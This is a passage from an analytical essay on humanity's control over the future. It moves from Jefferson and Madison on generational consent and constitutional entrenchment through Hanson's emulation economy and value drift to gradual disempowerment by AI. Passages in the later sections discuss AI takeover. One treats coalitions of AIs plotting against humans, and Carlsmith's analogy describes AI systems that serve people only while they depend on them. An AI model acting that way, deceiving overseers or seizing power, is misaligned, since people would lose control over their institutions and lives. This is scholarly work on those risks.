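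However, Jefferson's rule does not fully follow his own principle. Someone who turns 21 a year after a law passes must live under it for another 18 years without having had any say. Nineteen years is therefore too long if no one may bind others without their consent. If some binding is acceptable, its limit must be justified by something other than a mortality table.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) that the idea was a great one, but he gave three main reasons for doubting it.

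One of Madison's objections was that people inherit benefits as well as debts. Nature may give the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also pay for things later people need. Repelling an invader, for example, protects many generations, and paying for it might take more than 19 years. Madison thought the United States had taken on its own debt mainly for the benefit of posterity. His main requirement was that the living should not owe more than they had received.

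Madison also objected that frequent revision would make government unstable. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision might create new factions. If the people failed to agree on a new constitution in time, there would be no government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they would lapse too. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work hard. He expected the shrewdest people to profit from the uncertainty at everyone else's expense.

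His remaining argument was that we can infer people's tacit consent to an established law if they don't object to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would have no basis, because a minority has to accept the majority's decisions only if everyone first agreed to decide things that way. People born later never expressly agreed, so each of them would have to do so before any vote could bind them.

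Madison's first two arguments are strong, but the third holds only if people can object without undue burden. The obstacles to repeal that Jefferson listed matter here because the harder a law is to change, the less we can infer from its survival about whether people accept it. Madison admitted that the doctrine of tacit consent could be dangerous in practice, and said he would be glad to see Congress endorse Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens.

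### Clauses that are hard or impossible to change

Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Comparative Constitutional Law*, describe entrenchment as the degree to which a rule is immune from change by ordinary legislation. This immunity can come from the law itself or from political custom.

Article V makes the US Constitution difficult to amend. Two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states must call for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, so 13 of the 50 states can block an amendment that the other 37 want. The process can also be slow. Congress proposed an amendment about its members' pay in 1789, less than three weeks after Jefferson wrote his letter, and it took effect only in 1992.

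Article V also barred some amendments. Until 1808, no amendment could let Congress ban the import of slaves. That restriction lapsed after about twenty years, close to Jefferson's limit. Another, which has no end date, prevents any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees.

Two-thirds of both legislative chambers can amend most of the German Basic Law of 1949, but under Article 79(3) no majority can change certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt, but lawyers disagree about whether the replacement could abandon the protected principles.

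No clause can physically prevent people from writing a new constitution. The American framers ignored the amendment procedure of the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. We therefore need to look at what happens to constitutions in practice to see how much they bind later generations.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. It counts a change as an amendment if people followed the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. A constitution's lifespan ends when a country replaces or formally suspends it. Because 192 constitutions were still in force and their final lifespans were unknown, the study uses a survival model, a statistical method that can include incomplete lifespans.

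Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that constitutions last 17 years on average, with half likely to be gone by age 18 and only 19% remaining at age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the age by which half are gone at 19, and its conclusion calls Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire after 19 years "uncannily prescient". However, *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*, Hirschl's 2010 review of the book, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nine years.

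How long constitutions last also varies widely by region. Brian Christopher Jones, in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), found a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Western mean includes Britain's uncodified constitution, which he counts as 336 years old, and would be about 40 without it.

The match with Jefferson's number is probably a coincidence. He wanted each generation to choose its own laws, but many constitutions end because a ruler wants more power. In 1937, for example, Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas voided a constitution that would have barred his re-election in 1938. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, about one every six years, but Elkins and colleagues describe it as authoritarian throughout. Replacing the constitution so often did not give Dominicans much control.

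A long-lived constitution need not bind people tightly either. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes a paper in which Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. This fits their earlier results with Elkins. The three used each constitution's amendment procedures, such as the number of bodies that had to agree and the majority required, to estimate how easy it was to amend. A constitution that was much easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was much harder.

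Political scientists disagree about how much amendment rules matter. Some recent studies find that they have no effect. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) attributes this finding to poor choices of variables and methods. In any case, a constitution's age is a poor measure of how much earlier generations bind later ones, because an old constitution may have changed a great deal and a new one may be the work of a single ruler.

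### Lewis on power over descendants

A generation can also influence later ones by shaping what they want. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) examines this influence and asks who gains from what people call humanity's growing power over nature.

Lewis answered that some people use nature to gain power over others. Aeroplanes and radio also make people targets for bombs and propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over people who do not yet exist. If one generation uses it for selective breeding, he says, later people will be whatever that generation prefers, without having had a say.

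Suppose one age learns to make its descendants what it pleases, through eugenics and scientific education. Everyone who lives afterwards will be subject to that power. According to Lewis, they will be "weaker, not stronger", even if they inherit wonderful machines, because their ancestors have already decided how they will use those machines. On the account of control given earlier, these descendants could achieve goals very reliably but could not really set them. Lewis thought that this age would probably also have thrown off tradition, and so would have reduced the power of both its predecessors and its successors.

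He added that the later a generation lives, the fewer people will come after it, and so the less power it can have over the future. He concluded that the human race as a whole does not steadily gain power for as long as it survives.

The novelist Ayn Rand wrote angry notes in her copy of the book, which Lewisiana reproduces beside the text. She took Lewis to imply that nobody oppressed anyone before modern science. His argument doesn't need that claim, since new techniques can increase a kind of power that already existed. A better objection is that every generation shapes its children, and we don't usually say that parents who teach their children honesty have taken control away from them. Lewis distinguished teachers who pass on values they also consider themselves bound by from planners who choose values for others. This distinction helps, but plenty of real education falls between the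 two.

Lewis's case is also harder for Madison than Jefferson's was. If one generation could make the next approve of its laws, nobody would object to them, and Madison would have to infer that everyone had consented.

### Rules that give later people more power

Writers on precommitment, the practice of deliberately limiting one's own later choices, reject Lewis's apparent assumption that one generation's gain must be another's loss. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea of precommitment famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing, but sailors who heard them always steered onto the rocks. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, which let him listen and survive.

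In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict how people speak but also let them say complicated things. A generation that inherits a working government can spend its time on other problems, as Madison had also suggested.

Elkins and colleagues describe how a written limit can help citizens stop a ruler who oversteps. Citizens can succeed if they act together, but anyone who resists alone will probably fail and suffer for it. People also disagree about what counts as overstepping, and a clear rule gives them a shared signal. Mexico's constitution, for example, has limited presidents to one term since 1933. A president who wants to stay on knows that everyone can recognize the violation, and so may not try. By limiting the sitting president, the rule preserves future voters'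 power to choose someone else.

Precommitment is a good defence of rules that protect later people's ability to choose, such as regular elections, but a much weaker defence of rules that decide what they must choose. The clause on importing slaves constrained those who wanted to end the trade, and the people it harmed most had no part in writing it. Elster himself later argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, whereas Ulysses bound only himself. This is especially true of rules that bind later generations, because the people who wrote them will be dead for most of the time that the rules apply.

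### Adding up control across generations

If one generation can gain control at another's expense, we cannot say how much control "humanity" has until we decide how to add up control across time. We could, for example, count only the people alive now, require an equal share for each generation, or require that no generation fall below some minimum.

We can compare them by extending the earlier example, in which a generation's span is the gap between the results of its best and worst choices, as that generation rates them. These numbers are also invented. They are based on Madison's assumption that letting every law lapse is harmful and Holmes's assumption that a good constitution helps later people.

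| Arrangement | Generation 1's span | Generation 2's span | Generation 3's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laws lapse with each generation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A constitution that people can amend | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A code that nobody can change | 70 | 5 | 5 |

If only people alive now count, generation 1 should choose the unchangeable code, which gives that generation a span of 70. Once generation 1 has died, different people are alive, and the code is bad by the same rule because it leaves them with a span of only 5. Each generation would therefore approve of binding later generations but object to being bound by earlier ones.

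An equal share for each generation is closest to Jefferson's view that each holds the earth "fully, and in their own right". By this standard, letting all laws lapse is better than the amendable constitution, even though every generation would have more control under the latter. An invention that gave later people more power would also be a departure from equality. Another difficulty is that the last generation, which Lewis discusses, has no successors and so cannot have an equal share of power over later people. Jefferson avoids this because he gives each generation rights over its own time only.

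With a minimum span of 25, only the amendable constitution is acceptable. Generation 1 may have more control than later generations, as long as they have enough. Madison's requirement that the living should not owe more than they received is similar, but it concerns benefits and debts. The result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. At 15, letting all laws lapse would also be acceptable, and at 35 no option would be.

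A minimum span is also not enough to deal with Lewis's case. If generation 1 raised generation 2 to want exactly what it wanted, generation 2 could have a span of 80 and still make only the choices its parents had planned. The minimum would have to include some freedom for people to question the values they grew up with.

On the generation-relative reading, the amendable constitution counts as a loss of control because the span falls from 40 to 30. Yet generation 2 has more control than it would have if all laws lapsed. This reading measures the fall but not how much control is left.

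Of the three standards, a minimum seems the most defensible for constitutions, because it allows inherited rules that help later people and excludes those that leave them with almost nothing. A rough practical version is that a large and lasting majority must be able to change any rule lawfully. The US Constitution comes close, apart from the states' equal votes in the Senate. The German Basic Law meets this standard only if Article 146 allows a new constitution to drop the protected principles. Where no lawful route exists, people can still ignore the procedure, as the American framers did, although a permanent lock-in by technical means could remove that option too.

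## AI successors that live in ways people today would not choose

Advanced AI could produce successors that are not biological humans, and they might live in ways almost nobody today would choose, even if no one died to make room for them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes such a world in *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* (2016). Garfinkel calls the book the most serious effort to describe a possible future in detail, and notes that this future has many features most people today would not endorse.

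### The world of *The Age of Em*

An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of it on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, the em would have the scanned person's memories and would think and talk like them. Hanson assumes that engineers manage this before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and uses mostly standard social science to work out what would follow.

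Anyone with enough computer hardware could copy an em, so an employer could train one as a lawyer and then run a million copies. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people, because employers would want the best workers. Some copies would exist for only a few hours to do one task, then end or retire to a slower speed. He thinks ems would come to see such an ending as more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying.

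Ems would also live much faster than humans, because a mind runs faster on a faster computer. Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it experiences almost three years in one of our days. The economy in his scenario doubles every few weeks. The whole era might last a year or two by ordinary clocks, but a typical em would experience it as one or two thousand years.

Wages would fall until they barely covered an em's hardware, energy and cooling. Today a shortage of workers can keep wages high for a long time, because raising and training another person takes about twenty years. An employer of ems could make another copy instead, and would profit from doing so as long as an em earned more than it cost to run. At subsistence wages, most ems would have to work for much of their waking lives. Unlike poor humans, they need not feel hunger or illness, and they could spend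 their free time in comfortable virtual surroundings. Hanson expects most of them to think their lives are good.

In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans cannot compete with ems for jobs, so they retire and live mostly outside the hot, crowded cities where ems run. People who own land or shares become very rich because the economy grows so quickly. Those with no savings, insurance or anyone to support them could starve, and preventing this would require some provision for them. Humans would also struggle to follow events, let alone influence them, because a typical em would live through eleven months while a human slept for eight hours.

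Ems, or computer emulations of human brains, are a useful test case because they start out with human minds. Much of what people today would object to in a world of ems, such as the low wages and the short-lived copies, comes from competition among humanlike minds, not from alien values.

### Whether new possibilities amount to a loss of control

The forum commenter who thought of loss of control in terms of outcomes also asked Garfinkel whether human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stopped developing. The commenter doubted it, and thought that the values of humans 150,000 years ago, humans today and even Hanson's ems were not very different on some more absolute scale. The commenter worried that even AI that kills nobody opens up new possibilities that people today would endorse much less than what future humans would otherwise choose. To the commenter, humanity also seemed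 to be missing an opportunity to open up futures that people today would endorse much more.

Garfinkel agreed that values would not drift arbitrarily far, and he definitely agreed that AI opens up futures people today would endorse much less. But he thought farming had also opened up futures that foragers would have endorsed much less. If opening up such futures were enough to count as losing control, humanity would already have lost control when farming began.

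He did not mean this to be reassuring. He thought that AI could lead to a future that is "super alienating and bad", and that this future could be much worse by today's values than farming was by foragers' values. But he treated how good a future is as a separate question from whether people are free to choose it. Foragers who could not stop the spread of farming would have been no freer if farming had made everyone healthy.

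Garfinkel also conceded that AI differs from farming in an important way. Human biology biases people very strongly towards certain values, and perhaps sets hard limits on them, while AI systems need not have the same biases. Early farmers lived very differently from foragers but had the same kind of brain. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values. This difference makes farming a weaker guide to how bad the outcome could be, but it doesn't affect his claim about freedom.

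The commenter compares the futures that AI makes possible with the decisions that future humans would otherwise make, and so assumes that future humans would decide. If competition and drift prevent any generation from choosing, as Garfinkel thinks, then the alternative to a future shaped by competing AIs is a future shaped by competing humans. That future may well be better, because biology would limit how strange it could become, but nobody would have chosen it either.

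The commenter later found that Hanson had already written about this and seemed to agree with Garfinkel, while Paul Christiano agreed with the commenter. Garfinkel replied that he would not say he agreed with the main thesis of Hanson's post.

### Hanson's case that values drift anyway

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz describes Hanson as trying to place fears about AI within a broader context of value change and fear of the future. Hanson sets out the core of this view in *On Value Drift*. He writes that what happens anywhere depends on what the influential actors there want, how much power each of them has, and what the universe allows. People may mostly approve of changes in what the universe allows, but they have more reason to worry about changes in values or power, because they would like the future to be controlled by those with values close to their own.

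According to Hanson, values have consistently moved away from where they were, in what looks like a random walk (a path where each step goes in a random direction). He lists several causes. Competition spreads the winners' values. Power passes between groups more or less at random, which he calls influence drift. Individuals change their minds, and whole cultures change together. Some values change more slowly because people have built entrenched systems around them.

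Hanson expects values to drift faster when society changes faster. Social change has sped up in a few large jumps, which came with culture, farming and industry. He thinks another could come within a few centuries, when machines outcompete humans for nearly all jobs. If values drift like a simple random walk, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. So if AI made society change a hundred times faster, values would typically drift about ten times as far in a century as they do now.

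A random walk can drift arbitrarily far, but biology might pull human values back toward a centre. If it undid 10% of their distance from the centre before each new step, for example, their typical distance would level off at about 2.3 steps, however long the walk continued. If it undid only 2%, the typical distance would level off at about 5 steps. One of Hanson's readers argued that this pull would be much weaker for AI, because a software update can change an AI system's values.

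In *On Value Drift*, Hanson sees no obvious limits on how far human values could change either. He argues that human culture is flexible enough to support a very wide range of values, that genetic engineering will allow more changes, and that ems might modify their own brains directly. History offers some support, since people with much the same biology have lived in small foraging bands and in slave-owning empires. But people in all of those societies also raised children and made friends, so there could still be limits wide enough to allow everything historians have recorded.

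One critic understood Christiano to reply that humans would converge on true values if they had enough information and time to reflect. If so, people could recover from a good deal of drift by thinking carefully. The critic objected that values depend on more than information. Rich and poor people, or angry and calm people, might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments, and it isn't clear whose conclusions we should call true.

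Hanson accepts that AI not based on human brains could in principle have any values. But in the near term, he expects AI systems to take on roles humans once had and work alongside people, which should force their values to be fairly human-like. He thinks the main danger comes later, when humans or ems (emulations of human brains) no longer supervise AI systems closely.

Developers might be able to protect an AI system's values by storing them in a small, separate part of the system, with backup copies. But this would not stop power from shifting between AI systems. Suppose half of all AI systems value wilderness, the other half value only growth, and none of them ever changes its values. If the second group grows 2% a year faster, it will outnumber the first by more than fifty to one after two centuries, and the values of the population as a whole will have changed almost completely.

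Hanson also doubts that one small AI system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, because most progress comes from many small innovations that others can copy. Even if one did, he thinks it would only speed up the drift of influence for a while. He concludes that people who worry about value drift are really worried about the rate of change and the lack of a world government that could stop it, rather than about AI in particular. He thinks creating such a government now would be too hard and dangerous, though he could understand someone who disagreed.

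### AI systems as humanity's descendants

In an essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that future human-level AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AI systems to share our world, so they give the systems tendencies to value things like friendship, laughter, art, law and liberty. When those systems help to build better ones, they will usually pass these tendencies on.

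Hanson therefore thinks that people who treat AIs as invading aliens are making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection generally favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones. He compares them to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would eventually become dominant and might kill those who stayed behind. It could make sense for each population to support its own side if there were already two, but before anyone has left, the people who will live in space are some of our descendants.

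One weakness of this argument is that natural selection is a poor guide to what people should want. Couples who use contraception have fewer descendants, but we don't usually say they have made a mistake. The comparison with space also leaves out Garfinkel's point about biology. Settlers would have human brains, whereas AIs would inherit only what their developers managed to give them. Much of the disagreement is about whether that would include anything like love or friendship.

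If we accept the argument anyway, it changes who counts as "humanity". Biological humans could then lose nearly all their power while humanity, in Hanson's broad sense, kept its power or gained more. Lewis's warning about generations that shape their descendants would also apply to the people who train AI systems. Hanson thinks we should let our artificial descendants choose what they become.

Hanson does worry about cultural drift, which he gives on his home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. In the notes to an interview with him, *Robin Hanson*, Daniel Faggella summarizes his warning that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilizations robust, and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the current world order. His concern there is whether a civilization can last, but a successor that lasts could still live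 in ways that people today would hate.

### Carlsmith's replies

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI "other" it, meaning that they fear it and want to control it because it is different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, these people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

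Hanson can defend his position by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people fear, or that future humans will differ from us more than people expect. Carlsmith finds the first argument too weak. Developers may well train AI systems to fit into the human economy, but that doesn't mean the systems will have human-like values. An accountant can keep good books for clients he despises, and he may behave very differently once he no longer needs their money.

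Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that law and social pressure will keep protecting humans when AIs have most of the hard power. The retired humans in the world of ems depend heavily on this protection. Hanson expects ems to respect human property partly because they need the same laws to protect their own. But a group can respect property among its members and take it from outsiders, as European settlers in North America often did with the people already living there.

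One reader defended Hanson by arguing that AIs would not form a natural coalition against humans. The reader compared them to clever people, who could in principle unite and defeat everyone else but have different interests and don't see themselves as one group. An AI that plotted a takeover would also have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose the plan. Another reader answered that this argument assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. Even if the lack of a coalition prevents a violent takeover, it does much less to prevent a future that people would dislike, because AIs that never unite can still compete, and competition is enough to produce the ems' low wages.

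Carlsmith finds Hanson's argument about future humans more interesting. He thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by today's values if they had time to reflect. But if Hanson is right that human values will drift, for reasons that have little to do with reflection, until the world is worthless by our standards, then people who care about the future have a reason to try to steer it more. Future humans would be as concerning as AIs, without making AIs less concerning.

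One objection to shaping our successors' values is that we are glad the Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have been created with their own values rather than different ones. If people accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered. He thinks a better first test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they had left our values alone. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot give this answer because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

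Steering the future need not mean fixing today's values in place, because people can leave room for moral progress that they would approve of after reflection. Carlsmith argues that it need not mean brainwashing either. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in following moral rules. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never existed. He adds that current AI training raises more serious concerns about brainwashing, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch. He is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and thinks that people who work on AI alignment should be too.

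In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith asks whether it would be safe to leave the choice to humans. Value systems that agree about everyday cases can diverge sharply when someone pursues them to extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. Both would support a hospital, but if they could rearrange galaxies, a classical utilitarian might fill them with bliss and a negative utilitarian might leave them empty. Carlsmith believes that many humans would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he thinks the assumption that all humans would reach similar values after enough reflection is convenient and so far undefended.

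### Drift after the first AI systems are aligned

Even if developers align the first very capable AI systems, later ones might not keep the same values. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that avoiding this value drift is a separate problem from alignment. Values have changed between generations throughout human history, and species were evolving long before humans existed. He expects drift almost anywhere with variation and selection, whether or not humans can still compete with machines. He doesn't know of a good solution, and fears that some proposals, such as a permanent and very strict global regime to prevent cultural, biological and artificial evolution, might be worse than the drift.

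Someone objected that cultural change among humans would hardly matter once AIs held most of the power, because the AIs, or whoever directed them, could intervene if people drifted too far. The objector added that having twenty AIs instead of one would make no difference, since they would all pursue the same goals.

This is a good objection if the AIs share the same goals and keep them. It fails if their goals differ, because competition can then shift power towards some AIs even if none changes its goals, as in the example about wilderness and growth. Barnett therefore seems right that alignment alone does not stop drift. Aligned AI systems might help people stop it, but people would first have to agree that they wanted to stop it.

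### An invented example with a wider range of futures

How much new options matter depends on how one of them comes about. The following example, invented for this report, illustrates this.

Suppose people today rate possible futures from 0 to 100. Without AI, every future within reach rates between 40 and 60. AI widens that range to the full scale. Suppose also that deliberate choice leads to the best future in the range, competition leads to one a fifth of the way up the range, and random drift is equally likely to lead anywhere in the range.

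| What selects the future | Rating without AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | 60 | 100 |
| Competition | 44 | 20 |
| Random drift (average) | 50 | 50 |

The new options add 40 points if people choose among them and subtract 24 if competition selects. Under random drift, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 6 points to about 29. So we can't tell whether AI has made things better or worse just from knowing that it has opened up new possibilities, including terrible ones.

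The table also helps explain the disagreement on the forum. The commenter in effect compares competition with AI, at 20, with what future humans would otherwise choose, at 60. If competition would have selected the future anyway, the right comparison is between 20 and 44. Because 20 is lower than both figures, both cases are losses on the outcome-based reading. On the generation-relative reading, people lose control only if they would otherwise have been able to choose.

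AI also makes people's ability to choose much more important. Deliberate choice is 80 points better than competition with AI, but only 16 points better without it. If p is the probability that people will choose deliberately, and competition selects otherwise, the expected rating with AI is 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. This exceeds the rating for competition without AI (44) if p is above 30%, and the rating for deliberate choice without AI (60) if p is above 50%. Someone who expects competition to win without AI should therefore welcome the new options at a lower p than someone who expects people to choose.

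Competition can lead to a good outcome even when very few of the possible outcomes are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed to build them. Very few possible genomes produce working wings, but wings evolved too, because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, competition will produce the futures people want only if those futures also help someone compete. In Hanson's world, high wages for ems give no one a competitive advantage.

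Deliberate choice can also lead to bad outcomes, depending on who chooses. The table is based on choosers who rate futures as people today do. If the choosers, whether human or AI, had opposite preferences, the worst future they could bring about would be rated 40 without AI and 0 with it.

Hanson's world of ems is closest to the case in which competition selects the outcome. Most people today would probably rate it below the future they would have chosen, although they might change their minds if they gave enough weight to the ems' belief that their lives are good. Biological humans have less power in it than people have now, so it is a loss on the generation-relative reading unless ems count as people. If they do, it is less clear whether it is a loss, because no earlier generation had much power over the long run either. On the potential-based reading, it is a loss only if neither humans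 nor ems can ever bring the competition under control.

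## People who survive AI but lose their influence

The retired humans in Hanson's world live on what they own while ems do nearly all the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could put people in a similar position without anyone copying a brain. In its scenario, companies, governments and private users hand work over to AI because it is cheaper or better. No AI system seizes power, and none has to disobey its owner. After enough of these decisions, people have little influence over their societies, and perhaps over their own lives.

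### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence them partly on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. Institutions need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and obey the rules. An institution that treats people badly enough gets less of this, even if nobody organizes a protest.

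Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". For example, a factory owner who cares nothing about his workers still has to pay them enough that they turn up, and a king who wants a strong army needs soldiers healthy enough to march.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a factory owner no longer has to pay people to get it done. He might still pay them out of kindness or because the law requires it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much depends on human labour being needed, because no society has ever run without it.

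The argument assumes that AI will replace people at nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well. If new tasks keep appearing that only people can do, institutions will still need people, and most of the scenario will not happen.

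### The economy

In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most people therefore help to make what the economy produces, and their purchases influence what it produces. A café sells coffee to its customers because they have money, and most of them have it because someone pays them to work.

When AI does the work, the money that would have gone to wages goes to whoever owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to switch to AI even if their managers would rather keep the staff. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers. Employers have to follow safety rules and pay social security contributions for their workers, but they have few such obligations for AI. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may also lose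 business to one that does not. As people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, firms have fewer skilled workers to hire.

People might not get much warning from their wages that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

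People who earn less also buy less, which gives firms less reason to make what people want. Shareholders and people on state benefits would still spend money. But more and more of the economy could consist of firms selling to other firms, with AI systems deciding what to buy and sell.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and art, and describe how these compete and spread. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels often spreads because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage has had a limit, because if a belief ruined the communities that held it, there would eventually be no one left to pass it on.

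This limit is weaker if AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models then adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much to spread the personality, but it lasted partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

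AI can also offer patience and affection that many people struggle to find elsewhere, and someone who turns to an AI companion may be better off for it. But if most people get their news, advice and company from AI, they influence each other's beliefs less. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce more persuasive material much faster than people learn to resist it. Society took decades to become more aware of the risks of spam and social media addiction.

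This is the most speculative part of the scenario, since nobody has a good measure of how much people influence their own culture.

### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a key reason governments became more responsive to them. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Duvenaud sees liberal democracy as a historical aberration that spread because countries that gave their citizens power had better armies and more productive economies.

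Some evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so need less from taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them, and that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Norway also became rich from oil but remains a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its workers. A government that doesn't need taxpayers can probably ignore them more easily, but it won't necessarily do so.

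AI could also replace soldiers and police. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Obedient machines would not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started. AI systems could draft so much of the law that people would need AI to understand it. Elections might go on as before while politicians relied on AI systems for their proposals.

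### How pressure in one area defeats resistance in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, government and public opinion can do harm as easily as good. Voters might protect workers, and public opinion might restrain governments, but companies can also use their money to influence both governments and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades over smoking. If AI companies come to earn a large part of a country's income, they will have far more to spend on lobbying and advertising. Companies that invest heavily in AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

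Attempts to help people can also make them vulnerable in new ways. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can then afford to live, but they depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on them for taxes. If voters also ask the government to restrict manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If they instead demand more direct control over the government, anyone who can sway public opinion gains more control over it too.

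Competition between countries makes it harder to keep people in charge, because a country that does so might grow more slowly than its rivals or fall behind them militarily. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs, but to find that they have no policy that would slow automation. Voters would replace them with another party, which would face the same pressure. People could lose their influence this way even if nobody wanted that, just as farming could spread without anyone wanting the result.

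This explains how resistance could fail but does not show that it will fail. People with a basic income can still vote, and some governments have defeated powerful industries, including tobacco companies. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the strength of the pressures relative to the resistance, so their paper gives little basis for estimating the probability that resistance will fail.

### Richer people with less say

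Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy around them is enormous.

Suppose people today control all of an economy of size 100, and AI then makes it fifty times larger while the human population stays the same.

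| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Humans' share | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| What humans command | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| What AI systems command | 0 | 4,500 | 4,950 |

If the economy grows fiftyfold and people keep a 10% share, they will control five times as much as they do today. They might have better medicine and larger homes than anyone has now. But AI systems will control nine times as much as people do, so people will decide little about what the economy builds or which research it pays for. People need a 2% share to have as much as they do today, and with 1% they will have half as much.

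These totals don't account for things whose supply can't grow fiftyfold, such as land. If land prices rise fiftyfold along with the economy, people with five times the income can buy only a tenth as much land. They could have plenty of entertainment and medicine and still be unable to afford somewhere to live. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute even if people's share of the economy falls no further.

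Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably at first, perhaps for a long time, enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. Conflict would come once that economy had doubled enough times to make land, power or some other basic resource scarce. He imagines a small group of people living happily on one acre, while others begin to see this as selfish because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings.

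A culture can also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

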